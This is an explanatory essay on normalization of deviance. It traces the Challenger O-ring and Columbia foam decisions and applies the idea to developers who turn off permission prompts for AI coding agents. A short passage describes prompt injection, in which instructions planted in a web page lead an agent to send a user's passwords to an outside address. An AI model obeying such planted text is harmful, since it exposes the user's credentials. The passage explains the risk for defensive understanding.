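# Normalization of deviance: from the Space Shuttle accidents to developers' use of AI coding agents

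## What the term means and what coding agents ask of developers

Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which a group comes to accept departures from its own safety standard because no disaster has followed them. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in her study of the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Safety specialists later used the term in aviation and medicine. Since late 2025, some software developers have applied it to their own habit of letting AI programs write code and run commands with less and less supervision.

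"Normalization of deviance" sounds self-explanatory, which has made its meaning less precise. Vaughan used the term in a narrower and odder sense than most people do now.

### Vaughan's strict sense

Vaughan searched the Challenger records for wrongdoing. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had apparently found it among managers at NASA, the American space agency, who were under pressure to keep to a schedule and seemed to have broken internal rules to launch on time. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996, enlarged in 2016) spends its first chapter on this official explanation before disputing it. To call the launch misconduct, Vaughan needed violations of rules, so she chose the three most controversial apparent violations to study closely. *Theorizing disaster* (2004) recounts that in the thirteenth month of the project she found that all three actions had complied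 with NASA's rules, and she abandoned her hypothesis.

The commission and NASA understood the word "waived" differently. When commission members heard that a manager had "waived" a restriction on launching, they thought he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a formal document giving permission to proceed although a stated requirement was not met, and managers signed and filed it after an extra review. The commission therefore saw a violation where the manager had followed the rules and had the paperwork to prove it.

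Sociologists use "deviance" for conduct that departs from a norm, so the same conduct can be deviant by one standard and correct by another. In Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan said that people inside an organization can come to see as normal what outsiders regard as plainly deviant.

Her account includes a second deviation, in the hardware, which occurred before anyone's conduct came into question. The O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets, were coming back from flights with damage their designers had not predicted. NASA's procedures for deciding what to do about such damage stayed the same, and people followed them, but the amount of damage they counted as normal grew. *NASA Revisited* (Vaughan, 2006) describes an agency that accepted one anomaly, then more and more, until flying with damaged seals was routine. The "own safety standard" in the definition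 is therefore an earlier standard of the same group, which the group moved away from while obeying all its rules.

The first acceptance matters most. Engineers study the unexpected damage, calculate how much the part can stand, and set a limit. When the next mission returns safely, their decision becomes a precedent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a design allows no wear on a part. Inspectors find 1 millimetre, calculate that the part would survive 3, and approve it. The following year, 2 millimetres is within the limit and gets little discussion. When a part comes back with 3.5, the engineers argue about whether that is much worse than 3. Their baseline, the standard they use to judge current practice, is now the last decision, and they no longer consider the original requirement of zero wear.

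Intelligent people can normalize deviance too. NASA's engineers based each acceptance on analysis, and the warnings were hard to read. *System Effects*, Vaughan's chapter comparing Challenger with the loss of a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, describes what the engineers saw as the anomalies came in. A flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. When damage exceeded the accepted limits, the circumstances tended to be so unusual that nobody expected them again. When damage turned up often enough, the engineers took it as a sign that the Shuttle was operating as predicted.

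She adds two conditions that kept the process going. One was production pressure, meaning demands of schedule, cost or competition that make safety work look like delay. NASA did halt flights for problems that clearly threatened to bring a Shuttle down, but the schedule took priority over ambiguous problems that the vehicle seemed to tolerate. The other was what she calls structural secrecy, in which division of labour and reporting lines keep safety information from decision-makers without anyone hiding it. Senior reviewers at NASA knew about the damage, but to understand what it meant they depended on analysis by the project groups whose work they were reviewing.

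In the strict sense of the term, insiders follow their group's rules throughout, and only outsiders or later investigators see a violation. Vaughan writes in summary that "conformity, not deviance" caused the disaster.

### Turner's incubation period

The idea that disasters develop slowly is older than Vaughan's book. In *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), the British sociologist Barry Turner used the reports of public inquiries to set out a sequence of stages, which *Barry Turner* (Bills, Costello and Cattani, 2023) reproduces. People start with accepted beliefs about the hazards around them and take precautions to match. During the "incubation period" that follows, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, unnoticed or misunderstood, until some incident exposes them all at once and the disaster begins. Vaughan credits Turner with the insight that disasters have long gestation periods,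 and says that the Challenger evidence confirmed his findings about how information moves, or fails to move, inside organizations. But much of what accumulates in Turner's incubation period goes unnoticed, whereas everyone at NASA who worked on the boosters knew about the discrepancy in the seals, which they had measured and approved.

Both ideas share a weakness, which the American sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out in a passage that Bills, Costello and Cattani quote. Accident investigators examine systems that failed, but not systems with the same characteristics that haven't failed. Nobody investigates or writes books about organizations that relaxed a standard and turned out to be right, so it is unknown how often a long run of accepted anomalies ends without an accident. Anyone who identifies "normalization of deviance" before an accident is making a prediction, and a good share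 of such predictions may be wrong.

### The popular sense

Most people who use the phrase today have a simpler story in mind, in which someone knows the rule, breaks it, and stops worrying because nothing happened. Even careful summaries can suggest this version. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, published for the fortieth anniversary of the accident, defines the concept as a process by which departures from norms, here safety protocols, become ingrained in an organization. The article reports earlier that Vaughan found NASA had a clear procedure for its decisions and consistently followed it, but a reader could still finish it believing that NASA's engineers had got used to breaking the rules.

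Software developers usually encounter the term in its popular sense. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models (the AI systems, trained on text, behind products such as ChatGPT), uses it this way in his review of the year, *2025* (Willison, 2025). He admits that he lets his AI tools act without asking him first, "despite being deeply aware of the risks involved". This has not harmed him yet, which he says is the problem. The argument comes from an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. Unlike Willison, who knows the risks, Vaughan's engineers believed before the accident that it was safe to fly.

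The popular sense of the term is defensible. Vaughan herself says that the concept, though it came from a case in which nobody broke the rules, also helps to explain real misconduct, because people can do harm for their employer without seeing it as harm when everyone around them treats the conduct as ordinary. She suggests that it may also explain how social work agencies overlook evidence of abuse in foster families, and she calls the gradual acceptance of anomalies "part of all change". That last claim seems too broad, because if every change involves the process, finding it in a particular change doesn't help anyone judge whether that change was bad.

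The two senses require different evidence and different remedies. To show the strict kind, an investigator has to establish what the group believed and permitted at each step. Vaughan could do this because she had more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of interview transcripts from government investigators. A software team that gradually stops checking its tools is unlikely to document the change. To show the popular kind, an investigator only has to establish that people knew a rule, broke it, and grew less concerned each time nothing went wrong. Reminders and penalties may help with the popular kind, but they do little against the strict kind, because everyone is already following the rules. Vaughan concluded that dismissing NASA's managers would not prevent another accident, since their successors would face the same forces in the same jobs.

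Software adds a difficulty because it is often unclear whose standard is at stake. The caution that Willison sets aside is a default setting chosen by the company that makes the tool. A developer who changes it may not be breaking any team rule, or may work alone.

### What happens when a coding agent does a job

A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs commands, reads the results and continues, with little or no human action between steps. Claude Code, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2025, is the most prominent example, according to Willison.

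Suppose an online shop prints the wrong delivery dates in its order confirmations, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix them. In a cautious setup, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. The agent searches the project's files for the code that produces the confirmation, and reads whatever looks relevant.
2. It proposes a command, perhaps one that runs the project's automated tests. A command is a line of text that the computer executes. The same mechanism that runs a test can delete a folder or send a private file to a stranger.
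3. The agent stops and shows the command to the developer. This is the permission prompt: a request that the user approve an action before the agent carries it out. The developer can agree, refuse or tell the agent to try something else.
4. If the developer agrees, the command runs. The agent reads the output, edits the code, proposes the next command, and may go round this loop dozens of times.
5. When the tests pass, the agent presents its work as a set of added and deleted lines. In a team this usually takes the form of a "pull request", a proposal to add the change to the code that everyone shares. Somebody else reads the proposal and accepts it, questions it or turns it down. Programmers call this reading code review, and they practised it on one another long before agents existed.

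A person can therefore stop the agent at two points. The permission prompt comes before an action and protects the developer's machine, files and accounts, but it is a poor place to judge the quality of the finished code. Code review is better suited to that, but it comes after the commands have run. A reviewer can still catch a flaw in the new date calculation, but it is too late to stop the agent from deleting a folder.

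Both checks require attention. Willison writes that at the end of 2025, most coding agents asked for confirmation of almost every action by default. He thinks this default makes sense because a mistake by the agent could wipe a user's home folder. He also says that an agent with the prompts switched off "feels like a completely different product". Developers call that setting YOLO mode, for "you only live once". A plainer name is automatic approval.

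Developers can drop the prompts at less risk by running an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and accounts the agent can reach. A destructive command then destroys only what is inside the sandbox. Some agents run in sandboxes on the vendor's own computers and return a pull request. Willison considers it a big benefit that these agents can use automatic approval by default, because there is no personal computer to damage. However, a sandbox that holds a company's passwords and has an open internet connection can still leak the passwords, and sandboxing does not improve the code the agent writes.

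The leak can also start with prompt injection rather than a mistake by the agent. Prompt injection is text placed in material that a model reads, such as a web page, which the model then obeys as if it were an instruction from its user. This works because the model receives both the user's request and the web page as text, and has no reliable way to tell which instructions to follow. An agent looking up an error message could read an instruction to send the user's passwords to an outside address, and follow it.

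### The question about developers

Take a developer who has approved 200 commands in a row, all harmless, and who now turns the prompts off.

Her two hundred uneventful commands are evidence that the agent is reliable, but weaker evidence than it feels. An agent that had a 1-in-300 chance of doing something destructive on each command would get through 200 without an incident about half the time. And a clean record on ordinary work is very little evidence of how the agent will behave when somebody plants an instruction in a page it reads.

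Or she may have knowingly accepted a risk. In that case she can say what might go wrong and what she gains by taking the risk, and she may have moved her passwords off the machine first.

The remaining possibility takes longer to develop. After a year, all but one of the team work without approval prompts, new colleagues get laptops with the prompts already turned off, and the one person who still reads each command before approving it seems slow. Nobody decided that the check was unnecessary, but the team no longer thinks of it as a check.

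A developer who relaxes these checks may be learning that the tool is reliable, accepting a known risk, or losing sight of a standard. These cases look the same from the outside when she changes the setting, and she may not be sure herself which one applies.

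## The Challenger launch, 1986

Challenger broke apart because hot gas leaked through a joint in its right-hand booster rocket. Engineers at NASA and at the company that built the booster had been arguing about that joint since 1977. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers, published the joint's history in 1986, with dates, measurements and much of the correspondence. Vaughan studied the same history and reached a different conclusion from the commission's.

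### The joint and its seals

The contractor, Morton Thiokol of Utah, built each booster in steel segments filled with solid fuel, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama supervised the work. The segments travelled by rail to the launch site, where crews stacked four for each booster, with three "field joints" between them. At each field joint, the rim of the upper segment slid into a channel in the rim of the lower one. Two rubber O-rings, each 0.280 inches (about 7 millimetres) thick, encircled the joint and sealed the narrow gap between the metal surfaces. Another joint, also with two O-rings, connected the motor to its nozzle.

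According to the Rogers Commission, the joint had to seal in a fraction of a second. At ignition, pressure inside the motor pushed on a layer of putty that lined the joint. The putty was supposed to move like a piston, compressing the air in front of it and forcing the primary ring into the gap. If the primary ring failed, the pressure would push the secondary ring into place behind it. But the same pressure also widened the gap, which was fully open by about 600 milliseconds, so a ring that moved late might never seal it.

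If the joint worked as intended, hot gas never touched the rubber. Neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected gas to reach the rings, let alone burn them, so the designers had set no limit for how much rubber a ring could safely lose. Any erosion meant the joint was not behaving as they expected, even if it held.

### The backup that might not work

Engineers found a problem with the joint before any Shuttle flew. In September 1977 they tested a motor case by filling it with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. The two sides of the joint bent apart by as much as 0.052 inches, although Thiokol had calculated that they would press together. This reduced the pressure on the rings and could leave the secondary ring out of contact with the surface it had to seal against. Thiokol's engineers did not expect serious problems from this, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, did. He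 called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". He also drafted two further memos of protest, which his branch chief signed in 1978 and 1979, but the Commission found no reply to either.

In November 1980 NASA rated the joint "Criticality 1R". The 1 meant the joint's failure could destroy the Shuttle, and the R meant the joint was redundant, with one ring backing up the other. But according to the entry that gave this rating, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once the motor had reached 40 percent of its maximum pressure.

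The first ring erosion occurred on the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981. Gas burned away 0.053 inches of a primary ring in a field joint, nearly a fifth of its thickness. This was the deepest erosion ever found in a field joint on a recovered booster. Thiokol suspected that holes in the putty had caused the erosion and began tests. However, nobody raised the damage at the flight readiness review for the next mission. These reviews were a series of meetings before each launch. The contractor certified its hardware to project managers at Marshall (Level III), who reported to the Shuttle program manager in Houston (Level II), who reported to headquarters (Level I).

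In 1982 new tests convinced Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring, and on 17 December they changed the joint's classification from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1, which meant it had no dependable backup. NASA required that such a part be able to fail without losing the mission, so the joint needed a waiver. Michael Weeks of NASA Headquarters signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. He told the Commission that people in the program had thought the booster "one of the least worrisome things" they had.

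The new rating did little to change what people believed about the joint. Glynn Lunney, a former manager of the Shuttle program, had assumed the backup would work except in the rare case where every part was at the worst end of its permitted dimensions. The Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying with a single working ring told investigators he had thought the joint was already back to 1R. Documents at NASA and Thiokol still listed it as 1R long after the change. Managers who later accepted erosion because the joint had "redundancy" were relying on a backup that NASA had officially stopped counting on.

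### Five steps, twice

In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan identifies a sequence that the people working on the booster repeated as anomalies accumulated. They saw a signal of potential danger, officially acknowledged the increased risk, reviewed the evidence, officially accepted the risk, and launched.

On the tenth shuttle flight, 41-B, launched on 3 February 1984, two primary rings eroded, one in a field joint and one in a nozzle joint. Thiokol acknowledged this danger signal by filing a problem report, and its engineers then reviewed the evidence. They calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed at 3,000 pounds per square inch, roughly three times the pressure in the motor. The margin between the two figures was 0.005 inches. Engineers at Marshall objected. One complained that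 Thiokol had not shown how well a damaged ring would seal, and another warned that if the putty failed, both rings could burn. On 30 March headquarters nevertheless approved the next flight, 41-C, while accepting that it might erode a ring too. 41-C flew on 6 April, and a ring eroded. Headquarters had also asked for a formal review of the joint by the end of May 1984, but the final answer did not arrive until August 1985.

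The fifteenth flight, 51-C, launched on 24 January 1985 with its joints at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch so far. Gas blew past the primary ring in two field joints and left soot that Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, described as "absolutely jet black". Heat reached a secondary ring for the first time. A week later Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, acknowledged the danger by demanding a recap of every erosion incident to date. In their most thorough review yet, Thiokol's engineers reported that cold made this kind of leak more likely and that the same could happen on the next flight, but they judged the condition "not desirable but … acceptable". Mulloy's briefing to the next level at Marshall ran to 18 pages, but the version shown at headquarters on 21 February was a single chart that omitted the temperature. The chart cited the short exposure, the redundancy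 of the rings and the review for 41-C as grounds for accepting the risk. Two more rings eroded on the next Shuttle flight, on 12 April.

The baseline for acceptable risk had shifted by 1985, when headquarters approved the O-ring risk partly by citing the earlier approval. In 1984, reviewers had asked whether a ring could lose some rubber and still seal, and their limit of 0.090 inches assumed that the ring had sealed before the jet of gas struck it. In 1985, they were looking at rings that gas had passed before they sealed, a different and faster way to lose rubber.

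The amount of "normal" damage was growing partly because of a safety check. Before each flight, crews tested the joints by blowing air between the two rings. At low pressure the putty could hide a leaking ring, so NASA raised the test pressure in stages from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch. The stronger blast made holes in the putty, and at ignition hot gas shot through them onto the rubber rings. In nozzle joints, damage rose from one flight in eight at the lowest pressure to seven in eight at the highest. In field joints, it rose from one of the first nine flights to six of the next fifteen, by a count from the Commission's flight table, although its text says "over half". Mulloy and his counterparts at Thiokol knew about this side effect but accepted it because they could not otherwise be sure that the primary ring was sealing.

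### The launch constraint

On 25 June 1985, engineers in Utah opened a nozzle joint from mission 51-B, which had flown on 29 April. The primary O-ring had never sealed and had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum. The secondary O-ring had eroded by 0.032 inches but held.

Mulloy responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, an open problem blocked launches until engineers had either solved it or given sufficient reason to think it would not happen on the next flight. In practice, Mulloy testified, this meant presenting the latest data at each readiness review and showing that they stayed within past experience. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, from July 1985 to January 1986, and again for Challenger. He reasoned that crews had tested the failed joint at only 100 pounds per square inch, so the putty could have hidden a bad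 ring, and that testing at 200 would catch the next one. Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the Commission, pointed out that if the calculation of maximum erosion had failed for the nozzle joint, it was suspect for the field joints as well. Mulloy replied that the field joints were already getting the stronger test, but this did not show that the calculation was reliable.

Thiokol's engineers had meanwhile measured how quickly a squeezed ring springs back when the metal moves away from it. The ring stayed in contact at 100°F, lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F, and at 50°F had not recovered when they stopped the test after ten minutes. On 31 July Boisjoly warned in a memo that a repeat of the nozzle failure in a field joint could kill a crew. On 19 August managers from Thiokol and Marshall briefed headquarters in detail, recommending that work on a repair speed up and that flights continue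 in the meantime. Three days later the Thiokol supervisor Arnold Thompson called the problem "acute" in a memo that the Online Ethics Center reproduces, and added that "in the mean time flights are continuing".

In October the manager of Thiokol's ignition system, Robert Ebeling, opened a report on the repair effort with the word "HELP!" In December Thiokol asked NASA to close the erosion problem in its tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. When Rogers asked why, Brian Russell, the engineer who had drafted the request, said, "Because I was asked to do it." He explained that Marshall wanted old problems off the list. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but staff had mistakenly marked the problem as closed on 23 January 1986. As a result, the constraint did not come up as an open item in the final reviews for Challenger.

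### The night of 27 January

Forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at the planned launch time the next morning. That evening, managers and engineers in Utah, Alabama and Florida held a long conference call, which the Rogers Commission reconstructed from testimony. Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching with the rings colder than 53°F, the lowest on any previous flight. Boisjoly argued that cold, stiff rings would seal too slowly. Somebody answered that a flight at 75°F had also come back with soot behind a ring. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't.

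The engineers had better evidence than they realized. That night the group compared temperatures only among flights with damaged rings, and those temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had compared those flights with the undamaged ones. Field joints had suffered damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The boosters from one of those twenty flights sank, so whether its joints were damaged is unknown.

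Mulloy disputed the engineers' reading of the data. He also objected to creating a new temperature rule the night before a launch, saying it might delay flights until April. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly and Thompson repeated their case until they saw nobody was listening. Then Jerald Mason, the senior executive present, told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision, and Thiokol came back on the line and recommended a launch.

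Lund had presented the original recommendation himself. He told the Commission that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. That evening "the roles kind of switched", and he ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, which nobody could do.

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked whether anyone on the call disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. The program manager in Houston, the head of space flight at headquarters and the launch director all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objections. The Commission estimated that the joint that failed was at about 28°F on the morning of the launch, give or take 5 degrees, though a table elsewhere in its report gives 31°F. Less than a second after ignition, cameras recorded smoke at the joint.

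### Vaughan's three-part explanation

Vaughan's explanation begins with the engineers and managers at Marshall and Thiokol who worked on the joint. Through repeated reviews, they came to agree that the rings eroded, that the engineers understood why, and that the damage stayed within limits. She calls this process "the production of culture". Each review gave them more reasons to hold the belief, and a newcomer would have encountered it as established engineering knowledge. When Mulloy joined the project in November 1982, a year after the first erosion, the group already had an explanation for the problem.

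Vaughan explains why that reading seemed reasonable to everyone around them by pointing to "the culture of production", the assumptions that people across NASA and its contractors brought to work. They valued rigorous, quantified engineering, were accountable for following procedures, and had to keep costs and schedules under control. In her view, these expectations all counted against Boisjoly on the conference call, without anyone having to silence him deliberately. He had photographs and a judgment but no numbers, he was challenging a position that had passed every formal review, and his rule threatened the winter's launches.

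The remaining part, structural secrecy, explains why nobody higher up corrected the group. Arnold Aldrich, the program manager in Houston, told the Commission how information about the problem had bypassed him. Marshall had discussed it directly with headquarters, and the money for new test hardware had not gone through his office either. The booster project had also stopped classifying O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it no longer sent him anomaly reports about it.

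Structural secrecy does not explain everyone's actions, though. Headquarters heard the full history in August 1985, and the Commission concluded that the briefing was detailed enough to require a repair before the next flight. The officials at that briefing had the data and the authority to act, but the experts also advised them that it was safe to fly.

### The amoral calculator

A simpler explanation is that managers knew the joint was dangerous, weighed the danger against the schedule and risked seven lives. Vaughan calls this the "amoral calculator" account, and much of the public accepted some version of it after the hearings. The Commission came close to it, concluding that Thiokol's management had reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, the Commission's view was that managers knew, or should have known,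 that the joints were hazardous.

The waivers of the launch constraint help show why Vaughan gave up this explanation. Marshall's rules allowed flights to continue if there was a good enough reason to expect no repeat, and Mulloy thought he had one. His reason was wrong, but he did not break the rule. Still, the process was less open than this suggests, because the Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any readiness briefing.

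The people who opposed the launch had also accepted the risk before January 1986. Boisjoly testified that the secondary ring's good performance in the first 170 milliseconds had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly" under normal conditions. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's director for the motor, argued for a delay on the night of the call, but seven weeks earlier he had signed the letter asking NASA to stop tracking the erosion problem. The theory that ruthless managers overrode engineers who knew better doesn't explain why those engineers had agreed to keep flying for years.

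The launch also makes little sense as a deliberate gamble. On the afternoon of the 27th, Thiokol first suggested waiting until noon or later the next day, and NASA had already called off that day's launch because of crosswinds. A manager who coldly compared a short delay with the loss of a Shuttle would have waited, unless he thought the loss extremely unlikely. Vaughan asks how he came to think so. Mulloy's remark about April weakens this defence because it suggests that he had weighed a delay of a whole season rather than a single afternoon.

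### Perrow and McDonald

In the afterword to the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, his book on failures in complex technologies, Charles Perrow argued that the Challenger decision was an exercise of organizational power, and that Vaughan's cultural explanation loses sight of this. Much of what happened during the conference call supports his argument. Senior officials at NASA, Thiokol's customer, expressed displeasure, and Thiokol's executives sent their engineers' conclusion back for reconsideration. Four managers then made the decision without polling the engineers in the room. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor, so Thiokol's people already knew what was at stake.

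Vaughan accepts that power mattered, but in *The Trickle-Down Effect* (1997) she traces the pressure on engineers to earlier decisions by Congress, the White House and NASA's top administrators, who had committed the agency to a demanding schedule with too few resources. To working engineers, those decisions were simply the conditions of the job. Her reply works well for the years before 1986, when hardly anyone had to be overruled, but less well for the half hour in which Thiokol's managers overruled people who were telling them not to launch.

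McDonald was at the launch site in Florida during the call. He testified that he told Mulloy and Reinartz he could not understand how NASA could accept a recommendation to fly below 40°F, which he believed was the lowest temperature the motor was qualified for. He said he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry if something went wrong. He later retold this in his memoir, *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009, with James Hansen). If he was right about the limit, at least one insider saw a violation before the launch and said so, which conflicts with the strict sense of normalization of deviance.

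Mulloy answered at the time that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the fuel, which stayed near 55°F because such a large mass cools slowly. McDonald called this reading asinine. NASA had no written launch limit for the temperature of the joint, so Vaughan can reply that the two men disagreed about what the rule meant and that Mulloy sincerely believed he was obeying it. Memories of the evening also conflict. Mulloy and Hardy both recalled that McDonald's only comment on the call before the break was that Thiokol should consider the secondary ring's ability to seal, and Hardy took it as support for launching.

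On this evidence, Vaughan's account is strongest for 1984 and early 1985, when the written reviews show people using each acceptance of damage to justify the next. From the summer of 1985, engineers at Thiokol were losing the shared belief that the damage was normal. Boisjoly was predicting deaths, and Ebeling was telling colleagues that the company should not ship another motor until it had fixed the joint. By January the engineers no longer regarded the damage as normal, at least in the cold, and their superiors had to use their authority to get the launch approved. Normalization can explain why those superiors found the warning so unconvincing, but Perrow is right that their rank let them overrule the engineers.

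### Feynman's estimates

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher estimates of risk, and management gave the lower ones. At 1 in 100,000, he noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

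The thousandfold disagreement is a problem for any account that relies on a shared understanding of risk. It does not refute Vaughan, because her claim concerns the people working on one joint rather than the whole agency, and because Feynman asked his questions after the accident had given everyone reason to reconsider. But it suggests that NASA managers' confidence had little basis in the views of the people who worked most closely with the machinery.

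Feynman saw the same drift that Vaughan later described, writing that the criteria in flight readiness reviews often developed "a gradually decreasing strictness". He was especially scathing about the claim that the rings had a safety factor of three, which was based on erosion having gone only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail. Engineers build in a safety factor so that a part can carry a heavier load than expected without damage. The designers had expected no erosion, so a ring burned a third of the way to failure was evidence that they did not understand the joint, and no margin calculated from the depth of the erosion could be trusted.

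Feynman's *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* also points out that NASA's managers would not estimate the Shuttle's reliability from the failure record of earlier rockets, yet cited a historical record of mission success to justify their confidence. The Shuttle's own 24 safe flights could not support a failure rate like 1 in 100,000, since a run of that length would be unsurprising even if the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was correct.

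## The Columbia accident, 2003

Seventeen years after Challenger, NASA lost a second Shuttle and another seven people. Columbia lifted off on 16 January 2003, and 81.9 seconds later a piece of insulating foam from the fuel tank hit its left wing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas got into the damaged wing and the Shuttle broke apart. Foam had been coming off Shuttle fuel tanks since the first flight in 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how NASA came to accept the foam loss, and reproduces e-mails, log entries and meeting transcripts from Columbia's last flight.

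### A requirement that no flight met

The orbiter, the winged vehicle that carried the crew, launched attached to a large external tank of liquid hydrogen and oxygen. Foam insulation covered the tank to prevent ice from forming, because falling ice could damage the orbiter. Tiles on the orbiter's underside and panels of heat-resistant carbon composite on the front edges of its wings protected it from the heat of re-entry. This covering was fragile, and parts of it were so soft that a light press of a thumbnail would mark them.

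The shuttle's original specification allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, except material that heating normally wore away. It required the orbiter's covering to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a one-gram paper clip dropped from 80 centimetres.

Columbia broke this requirement on the first Shuttle flight, in April 1981, when debris damaged its tiles and NASA had to replace more than 300 of them. Engineers said afterwards that they would have had trouble clearing the flight if they had known what the tank would shed. Debris damaged the orbiter on every later mission. NASA had pictures of 79 missions, and they show foam coming off on 65. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 dents in their tiles.

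In 1986 managers still treated foam as a hazard. Arnold Aldrich, the Shuttle program manager, told the Rogers Commission that the handling of foam damage was an example of how well his program managed risk.

### From hazard to repair job

After each flight, NASA could record a problem as an "in-flight anomaly". Someone then had to solve it or show that it was no threat before the next launch. Foam losses went through this process for two decades, but what counted as solving them changed.

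The biggest pieces of foam came from the left bipod ramp, a foam wedge, shaped by hand, that covered one of the fittings joining the tank to the orbiter. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this ramp had lost foam seven times, including on Columbia's last flight.

| Launch | Foam lost at the left ramp | How NASA handled it |
|---|---|---|
| June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Anomaly, closed after repairs to the orbiter |
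| January 1990 | Part of a larger patch up to 28 inches across | Anomaly, closed with trapped gas as the suspected cause |
| June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | Two anomalies, closed on different grounds |
| October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Nobody noticed until 2003 |
| March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Nobody noticed until 2003 |
| October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | An "action", with no anomaly recorded |
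| January 2003 | About 20 by 10 by 6 inches, by an early estimate | Anomaly, recorded after the strike |

NASA had usable pictures of the ramp for only 72 missions, so the known rate was about one flight in ten.

NASA set the pattern for its later responses in 1983, when managers closed the foam anomaly because workers had repaired the tiles. The paperwork for the next launch included nothing about preventing foam loss. By 1990 reviewers were calling foam damage a "turnaround issue", one that affected how long the orbiter needed between flights. After the foam loss of June 1992, one office closed its anomaly as an "accepted flight risk", while another closed its own on the grounds that foam loss was not a safety issue. Under NASA's definitions, an accepted risk was a known threat that could not be eliminated and was unlikely to recur, whereas "not a safety issue" meant that there was no threat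 to the crew or vehicle. Foam loss recurred on most flights, so it did not fit the definition of an accepted risk either.

In 1993 managers closed two more foam anomalies as "in-family", meaning within past experience. Columbia launched in November 1997 and came back with 308 hits, 109 of them larger than an inch. The tank project tried fixes over nine flights, all of which shed foam. NASA closed the anomaly after the tenth flight because the shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level". The Board said this was the level NASA had been used to before.

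NASA also had an earlier warning of how dangerous debris strikes could be. In December 1988 debris, probably from the nose of a booster, tore a tile off Atlantis and left 707 dents. The missing tile happened to cover a thick aluminium plate. The mission's commander, Robert Gibson, told the Board that without the plate the heat might have burned through. On that flight, as soon as NASA learned of the strike, it asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robotic arm.

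NASA came to see foam damage as routine more easily than it seems in hindsight. It had expected to replace tiles after every flight and had budgeted for it from the start, so repairing foam damage looked like more of the work that crews were already doing. When the Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the two accidents, it found no series of increasingly worried memos about foam like the one the booster engineers had written before Challenger.

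### The strike of October 2002

Three months before Columbia's last launch, foam from the left ramp hit a booster on Atlantis and tore a hole about 4 inches wide and 3 inches deep in its insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended recording an anomaly. A board chaired by Ron Dittemore, by then the program manager, instead assigned the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix. This was the first time NASA had given this lower status to a foam loss it had noticed from the ramp. The answer was due on 5 December, after the planned date of the next launch. NASA later moved the deadline to after Columbia's planned return, choosing to fly two missions before it had the answer.

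At the readiness review on 31 October, the tank's manager argued that the shuttle could keep flying because foam had never caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights, the design and process had not changed, experienced people had applied the foam, and another loss of foam was no more or less likely than before. The Board found that the design had changed. On the last point, it noted that the manager could just as accurately have said that foam loss was as likely on the next flight as on previous ones.

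Headquarters' safety office put the chance that the ramp would hold at 99 percent. Its calculation left out the three earlier losses that NASA knew about, and it treated flights with no pictures of the ramp as flights with no loss. Reviewers objected to the claim that foam was not a safety issue, but they changed the label to "accepted risk" and approved the launch. Because the October strike was classified only as an action, the rules did not require anyone to discuss it at Columbia's readiness review, and the documents from that review do not mention it.

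Production pressure probably influenced these decisions. NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004, which meant ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. Delaying the next launch after the October strike past early December would have put that date at risk and kept a station crew in orbit beyond its 180-day limit. The Board showed that these constraints existed and that managers knew about them, but said only that the schedule "appears to have influenced" the choice.

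### Columbia's sixteen days in orbit

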